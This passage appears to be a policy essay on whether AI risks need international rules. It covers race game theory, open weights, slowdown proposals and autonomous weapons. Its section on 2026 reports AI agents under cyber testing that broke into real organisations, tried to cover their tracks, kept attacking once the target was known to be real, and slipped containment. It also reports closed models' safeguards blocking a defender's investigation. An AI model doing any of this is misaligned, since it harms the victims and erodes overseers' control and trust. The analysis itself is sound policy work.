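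The host country bears only a small share of the loss, but that share may still be huge. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's population hosts a developer, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would save an expected 10,000 lives a year, 400 of them in the host country if deaths follow population. At 10 million dollars a life, it is worth 4 billion dollars a year to the host and 100 billion to the world. The host would pay for a safeguard costing 3 billion dollars a year without any treaty, but not one costing 20 billion, although the world would gain five times that amount. So a state that believes in the danger will do a good deal alone, but it may do much less than other countries would want.

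Countries can defend themselves against pathogens with disease surveillance, stockpiles and vaccines, but these work slowly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first fully tested vaccines that December, after about 1.5 million reported deaths. Companies that make DNA to order provide an earlier checkpoint, and many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences. A buyer refused by one company may find a less strict one abroad, so screening is another weakest-link problem. Pathogens are therefore the hardest of the four harms for one country to control, because a country with excellent rules for its own developers and suppliers can still suffer the full consequences of poor rules elsewhere. Chemical weapons are a more ordinary policing problem, and existing inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention help.

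### The agent break-ins of 2026

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026, agents from four American developers entered the systems of real organisations while companies were testing how well the agents could hack. The developers had meant the agents to attack only simulated targets.

The largest case began at OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents being tested, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. The agents also got into four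 accounts at four other services. They used one account as a staging post and another to store data, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of them led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, recounts that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. According to Martin, Meta's models also reached real systems.

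The known damage was modest. The intruders obtained some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to rebuild part of its systems but found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. In Anthropic's most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

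It is hard to say how many borders the agents crossed. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and much of its staff in Paris, so the best-documented attack was largely by one American company's agents on another American company. Anthropic did not name the three victims in its account or their countries, but the account shows that geography did little to restrain the models. One model searched roughly 9,000 targets on the open internet before it found a way into a company it had no reason to attack. Another made a harmful program public for about an hour, during which anyone online could have downloaded it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the program, including one belonging to a security company that the model had never targeted.

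The developers and their contractors could have done the most to prevent these incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, its testing partner, had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped. Google's incidents also happened in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The victims could also have helped, since several of the break-ins relied on weak passwords and similar lapses, but two of the three victims in Anthropic's incidents noticed nothing until the company told them.

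These precautions cost little, and the state that hosts a developer can require them without consulting other countries. American law could plausibly prevent most repeats of the break-ins, which were accidents in a few American companies' tests with safeguards deliberately removed. This is a strong argument against international rules for this kind of accident, but it depends on competent testers being able to keep agents contained. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee this. AISI, a government tester, has also had to publish an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber testing.

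Evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. In Anthropic's three cases, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the most recent one stopped, though the company cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. In AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than its predecessors. If an agent kept itself running on computers rented in several countries, the developer's government could not shut it down alone. None of the agents in these incidents did that, but OpenAI's agents did use other companies' services as intermediaries, which is how control over such an agent would become split among several parties.

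*Who could investigate?* Hugging Face told the police and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but when it published its account on 16 July it still did not know which model was responsible. The answer came five days later from OpenAI, as described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They went as guests. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists what METR believes a thorough inquiry needs:

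- the ability to run every model involved;
- complete transcripts;
- interviews with staff;
- searches of the training data.

Police in a foreign victim's country could request any of this only through American authorities or with the company's consent. The European Commission has more leverage because the EU market is large. In December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

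Disclosure is the other weak point. Within days of discovering the break-ins, Anthropic told the victims it could reach. Google kept its incidents quiet for months (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). A developer gains little by admitting to a break-in that nobody has noticed, and its government may not care much if the victim is abroad. National rules could currently prevent most of these accidents, so the better argument for joint rules is that foreign victims need to be told promptly and their investigators need access to evidence.

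### Foreign influence campaigns

Influence campaigns cross borders by design. An operator in one country uses a model, perhaps from a second country, to write messages or run false accounts aimed at voters in a third. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. These experiments measure the effect on people who were given the text to read, whereas a real campaign must first get people's attention. The results are therefore better evidence about the cost of producing propaganda than about its power to change an election.

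When a government runs the campaign, the state best placed to stop it wants it to succeed and bears almost none of the loss. These incentives are the reverse of those in an accident. Two governments that each fear the other's campaigns might still reach an agreement, but neither could easily check compliance, and each could blame its own campaigns on private citizens. The state that hosts the model can make its developer close the operators' accounts, but the operators can then switch to another model. Many models would do, because writing persuasive text does not take frontier capability.

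A country has more power over a foreign influence campaign than over a pathogen, because the campaign usually reaches its audience through a few large platforms that do business in that country. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. But national defences can also do harm. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate, and critics thought the annulment did more damage than the campaign. Governments also disagree over which foreign speech is illegitimate, and some would welcome a treaty that let them suppress criticism from abroad. Sharing evidence about campaigns is useful, but the case for common rules on content is weak.

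### Open-weight release

Each of these harms is harder to control when the model is open-weight. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, close accounts and fix faults after release, but it gives up these powers when it publishes the weights.

A government that distrusts a foreign open-weight model, such as one of the many from China, can forbid its ministries to use it or make domestic companies test it first. These measures protect the country from faults in the model, such as biased answers or insecure code, but not from attackers abroad who use the same model. One state's decision to allow publication therefore exposes all the others to this risk, including those that would have blocked publication.

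The risk that a dangerous model will be published depends heavily on how many states could allow it. Suppose that five countries have developers capable of building such a model, and that each country independently has a 10 per cent chance of allowing publication in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. If four of them agree never to allow it, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so an incomplete agreement can be well worth having. But if the fifth is determined to publish, the other four's restraint only delays publication. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a related difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Even if all five countries mean well and differ only in their estimates of the risk, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and it is the most likely to have underestimated the risk.

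A country that restricts only its own frontier models can probably delay the spread of their cyber abilities by months rather than years, though defenders can use that time to repair their software. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, the open models matched the closed frontier of four to five months earlier, whereas open models in early 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. At that pace, by about spring 2027 anyone could download a model with the abilities AISI reported in December. It may take longer, because the open models were further behind on the cyber ranges, which demand long attacks without human help, and AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

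However, openness helped the main victim of 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company attacked by American agents. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its premises. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

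Openness also lets people build on a model without getting a foreign company's permission or paying its prices. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that "responsible openness" is essential for India and the global South. An international rule against open weights would take these benefits from countries that did little to create the danger, and would leave them dependent on the few countries that host frontier developers.

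The two sides are partly arguing about different capabilities. Open models help defenders find flaws in software, and once a fix exists, anyone can install it within hours. People cannot fix their immune systems that way, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would help attackers far more than defenders. Most open models are far from having that capability, so restricting them all would be hard to justify. Under a narrower rule, every country with a capable developer would test models for a few extreme capabilities before publication. The case for such a rule is already good for biology but less clear for cyberattacks, where it depends on how quickly organizations such as hospitals can install fixes in practice.

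### The duty not to cause serious harm abroad

International law already requires states to prevent some kinds of harm to other states from their territory. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters struck two British warships. It said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The Court reaffirmed the duty to prevent significant environmental harm in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

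The duty requires a state to take the measures that a responsible government would take, a standard lawyers call due diligence. A state breaks the law if it neglects those measures, but not merely because harm occurs. The standard becomes stricter as the danger grows. In principle this suits AI well, since it would oblige a state that hosts a frontier developer to supervise the risks its companies create for foreigners, without any new treaty.

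How far the duty extends to AI is uncertain. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm that cover only harm through physical consequences. An engineered virus would qualify, but stolen data probably would not. For cyber operations, a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but called this a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by independent lawyers of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats it as binding, but several governments do not.

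Attribution is also difficult, for two reasons. First, it can be hard to find out whose system did the harm. Hugging Face had skilled staff and thousands of records, but it could not identify the model until the model's developer came forward. The developer of an open-weight model may never be able to do this, because the model runs on someone else's machines. Second, the law does not normally treat a company's acts as those of its government. OpenAI's agents were not acting for the United States, so a foreign victim's government would have to show that American authorities had themselves failed to take due care.

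To show that, it would need to establish what the authorities knew and what reasonable supervision looks like, and both are hard to establish. The public knows about the alert of 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it. The Court recognised a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*, where Albania held the evidence, and allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference. Watching a strait for minelayers is a familiar task, but states have not agreed on what careful oversight of an AI test involves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. After the break-ins, a government could hardly claim that it did not foresee agents escaping from tests, as it plausibly could have in the spring of 2026.

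Some treaties make a party pay for damage even if it took proper care. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Conventions on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was to blame. Tran considers strict liability and shared compensation funds as possible models for AI, but doubts that rival powers would agree to them soon and proposes no specific institution.

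Such a scheme would suit break-ins by a known developer's AI agents, where the victims can be identified and the losses counted. It would work less well for open-weight models because, unlike the satellite that fell on Canada, a model that thousands of people have copied and altered has no single operator. Making the original publisher pay for every misuse would effectively ban publishing, but exempting it would leave many victims with nobody to sue. Compensation would also come too late in a pandemic, and the damage would exceed any developer's ability to pay, so liability cannot replace rules that apply before release for that danger.

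## Does competition between countries prevent adequate national rules?

A race between countries, unlike a spillover, can defeat a national rule even if all the harm would fall at home, as the example of bank capital showed. A government may want companies to test each new model for three months before release, solely to protect its own citizens, but drop the idea for fear that a rival country's companies will use those months to overtake its own.

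Much of the competition in AI is between companies, and a national regulator can manage it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one company cuts safety testing, others come under pressure to follow, until all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer and none has gained an advantage. If those companies all answer to one government, a law that binds them equally solves the problem, so only competition between jurisdictions could require international management.

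### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Countries A and B each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A goes fast | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 2 by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and end up with 4 instead of 6. Promises do not help, because each country gains by breaking its own. The countries need a way to detect when one of them goes fast, and a penalty of more than 2 for doing so.

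If fast development by either country or both carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the expected payoffs in every cell except the top left fall by half.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, although each could catch a hare alone. If B is careful, A does best by being careful too, so neither country wants to be the first to abandon mutual restraint. But if A expects B to go fast, it still prefers to go fast as well, which gives it 2 instead of 1. With these numbers, A will be careful if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will be. Each country lacks assurance that the other will be careful. Inspections can still help, but as evidence of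 the other side's intentions rather than as a threat.

The first game turns into the second once the chance of disaster passes 25 per cent, because going fast against a careful rival is then worth less than 6. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem of this kind. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. If that assurance would be enough to make both slow down, they are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

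But both countries have to believe in the danger. If B puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, it expects a payoff of 7.6 from going fast while A is careful, so it goes fast. A knows this and goes fast too, even though it thinks the danger is great.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

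Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake by cutting safety, but it would then face a higher chance of disaster. It prefers to lose unless it can win with a safety level above (1 − *e*) times the leader's. A leader who is ahead by *Δ* can therefore maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, so a race is more dangerous when the lead is small.

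If the teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*). If each knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). Both levels are capped at 1. For full enmity and *μ* = 2, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
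|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. The race is also more dangerous when teams know more, because those that discover they are level take fewer precautions. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. The risk also depends heavily on *μ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 1 instead of 2, two teams that know nothing face a 50 per cent risk instead of none.

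The pattern in these percentages is relevant to national regulation, although none of them is a forecast. When a government requires its companies to meet a common safety level, they act more like a single competitor. Domestic law can therefore make a race less dangerous, even though it cannot end the race.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. A team that expected to suffer less than its rivals would take more risk. A windfall clause would commit firms to share extreme profits. This would reduce the gap between winning and losing, so it would have much the same effect as lower enmity.

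The result about information is the least secure. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close, but can relax when they learn that they are far apart. Even under the original formulas, ignorance is not always safer. With *μ* = 1 and enmity of one half, two teams face a 56 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know everything.

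The original model also has each team choose only once, whereas real developers can watch one another and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while facing a shared danger. Racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, much as in the two tables of payoffs. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, which suggests that openness helps rivals more when they are trying to keep an agreement than when they are not.

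*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three reasons why competing firms take too much risk: they discount the future, they ignore harm to others, and they want to beat their rivals. Only the third is a race in the strict sense, so evidence that developers are moving too fast does not by itself show that competition is the cause.

### If nobody can control the winner's system

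A government that expects to lose control of a very powerful AI gains nothing by building it first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that racing makes losing control more likely. Much safety research consists of evaluating existing models, so a race leaves less time for research at each level of capability. It also draws people and computers away from that research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects a race to encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

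Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high if the United States races for dominance through a national project, and as low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long regarded loss of control as the default outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

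*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because harm that would hit both sides equally cancels out of each side's calculation. The second payoff table gives an example. If B is going fast anyway, A faces the same chance of disaster whether it goes fast or slow, so it does better by trying to win. Raising that chance from 50 to 90 per cent cuts A's payoff from 2 to 0.4 if it goes fast and from 1 to 0.2 if it goes slow, so going fast is still twice as good.

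The argument for restraint assumes that the rival country would also hold back, while the argument for racing assumes that it would not. But even if the rival is determined to race, joining it may add to the danger. Suppose that one fast country creates a 50 per cent chance of disaster and two create an 80 per cent chance. If B goes fast, A's expected payoff is 0.8 if it also goes fast and 1 if it stays careful, so A does better by holding back even without an agreement. How much danger a second racer adds is therefore crucial, but nobody has measured it.

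Whether competition prevents adequate rules also depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. In the Armstrong model, such officials have an enmity close to 1. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that they would be right. He asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, since one country can have the best model while another has more factories, robots and energy.

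Some officials have the more ordinary goal of gaining market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the race with China as a "business strategy" and measured success by the market share of American chips and models, according to Axios (2025). A country that loses market share loses income, as the banks in Basel's member countries feared they would. Fear of that loss can still weaken national rules, but it is a poor reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe.

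### Have companies moved to escape rules?

There is little evidence so far that AI companies move to escape safety rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. That spring OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but it made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product disadvantages European users, but the company must still follow European rules for the products it sells there.

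Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, is a clearer example of relocation. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, probably more because of American restrictions on chip sales and on investment in Chinese AI than because of any safety rule. The move did not put the company beyond the Chinese government's reach. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, Chinese authorities opened a review of the sale.

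Companies can move computing work abroad more easily than they can move their headquarters. A Chinese developer that cannot import advanced chips may be able to rent them in a third country. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Washington to crack down on this practice. It is a form of regulatory arbitrage, though the rules being avoided are export controls.

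Research on pollution rules also suggests caution about predictions that companies will move abroad to avoid regulation. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the evidence, found that strict rules do have some adverse effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants, but that these are small compared with other trends. The comparison with AI is not exact, because a training run is easier to move than a steelworks.

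Whether a company can avoid a rule by relocating depends more on what the rule applies to than on how strict it is. The AI Act covers models placed on the EU market wherever they were trained, so a company that moves abroad must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. Relocating is an easier way to avoid rules about training a model or using it inside the company. Developers have not yet faced many burdensome rules of this kind. The lack of relocation so far is therefore good evidence that product rules don't drive companies away, but it is only weak evidence about how they would respond to limits on development.

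### Competitiveness as an argument

Companies can use the threat of foreign competition to oppose regulation without moving abroad. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that since the mid-2010s, mainly industry-motivated actors have invoked an arms race with China to resist regulation. They used this argument against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms, neither of which had much to do with the safety of frontier models.

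In Europe, competitiveness was one of two reasons for delaying parts of the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. That November the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission presented this as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive, but it also said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which would have been a problem even if Europe had no competitors.

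In the United States, the federal government has cited the AI race as a reason to limit state regulation. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies could not win the race under a patchwork of state rules. Differing state rules are a real nuisance, but a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one, so the order's argument supports uniform rules more than weak ones.

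California tested these arguments twice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and made the largest developers liable for some serious harms. The AI Now Institute recounts that OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic gave only hedged support, saying that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the leading companies are still in California.

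Other rules survived as well. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. China has required developers to register public chatbots with the government since 2023, although American opponents of new rules often assume that it leaves developers unregulated. The requirement mostly serves to control content, but it also delays releases. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. The government did this without waiting for China to do the same.

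Competition has thus delayed and weakened national rules more than it has prevented them. Most of the rules that remain require companies to disclose something or follow a procedure, which takes a developer little time. A legislature can also fail to act because it mistakenly believes there is a race, but correcting that mistake requires better evidence rather than a treaty.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

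In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies asked for limits that would cost time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of agents might do. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
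2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and xAI, responded favourably. Politicians were less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms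 as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Two more proposals came on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Amodei (2026) outlined a law with a "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

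Rivals who cannot agree on what slowing down means cannot reassure one another that they are doing it or punish cheating, and proposals for measuring it differ. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) asked in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* whether "paced" development would mean limits on capabilities, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers caps on the computing power that companies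 use for AI research.

Competitors who agree to develop AI more slowly may be breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, Congress could settle this by itself, by permitting such agreements or imposing the limits directly.

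Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In November a monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This may not be hypocrisy, because a company in either of the two games would go fast as long as it expected its rivals to, even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

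The proposals depend on China to different degrees. Outside evaluators and a short waiting period require no foreign consent. But Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a condition Bauschard calls the "China clause". That lead may be four or five months, based on the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on cyber tasks, which included only those Chinese models with published weights.

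Lifland's estimates show which waiting periods would fit within such a lead. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. If a few months are enough to make the technology safe, the United States can take that time alone. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, in which case international coordination is probably necessary too. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to align powerful AI with human intentions, and much less about China.

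China's response was hostile. The commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan, and the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, noted that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation but asked for chip restrictions to slow it down. This is a serious objection in a stag hunt, because a country that openly tries to widen its lead gives its rival little assurance that it will cooperate. Singer suspects that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

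A domestic limit in the United States would stop American companies from racing one another and, going by Lifland's figures, could gain some months. It could not gain years unless the United States accepted losing its lead or persuaded China to slow down as well. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, therefore goes too far in arguing that limits which bind one country would be "symbolic at best".

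### Autonomous weapons

Military AI is the clearest case of competition between states. A drone that must wait for an operator's approval reacts more slowly than one that chooses its own targets, and an enemy can jam its link to the operator. An army that requires a person to approve every decision may therefore lose battles to one that does not. Because the competitors are governments, no national regulator can impose a common rule on them as it can on companies.

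States do restrain themselves to some extent. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department that wants the weapons also decides what is appropriate.

On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision partly supports the view in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* that autonomous weapons are ready for a targeted regime. But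 the talks work by consensus, so either country can block a binding text. Nine days after the Geneva decision, according to the news site DefenseScoop, an internal Pentagon memo set October 2027 as the target for opening a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The prisoner's dilemma predicts American and Russian reluctance, but there is also a simpler explanation. A state that expects to have better weapons than its rivals may not want mutual restraint, even if it is assured that they would comply.

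Earlier weapons treaties had mixed results. More than 160 states joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has lasted better. All three great powers joined it before such lasers were widely used, when armies had little need for them. Autonomous drones are more like mines than blinding lasers, because armies have already seen what these drones can do in the war in Ukraine.

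Nuclear weapons are an exception within military AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither side would gain from a launch caused by a software error, so each has reason to keep its word as long as it believes the other will. A credible declaration on this issue may therefore be quite useful even without inspectors. A limit on autonomous drones would need much more than a declaration, because a state that secretly broke it could win a war.

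## Does the concentration of computing power call for international rules?

A limit on frontier AI development would be easier to check than one on autonomous drones, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in large data centres. The few states that control the supply of those chips can decide who gets them without a treaty, and most other states depend on their decisions.

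### Who has the computing power

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the country has 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022. China has about 10 per cent, including chips it makes itself, and all other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

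The supply chain is even more concentrated. The table's figures for Nvidia and TSMC come from Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute.

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan |
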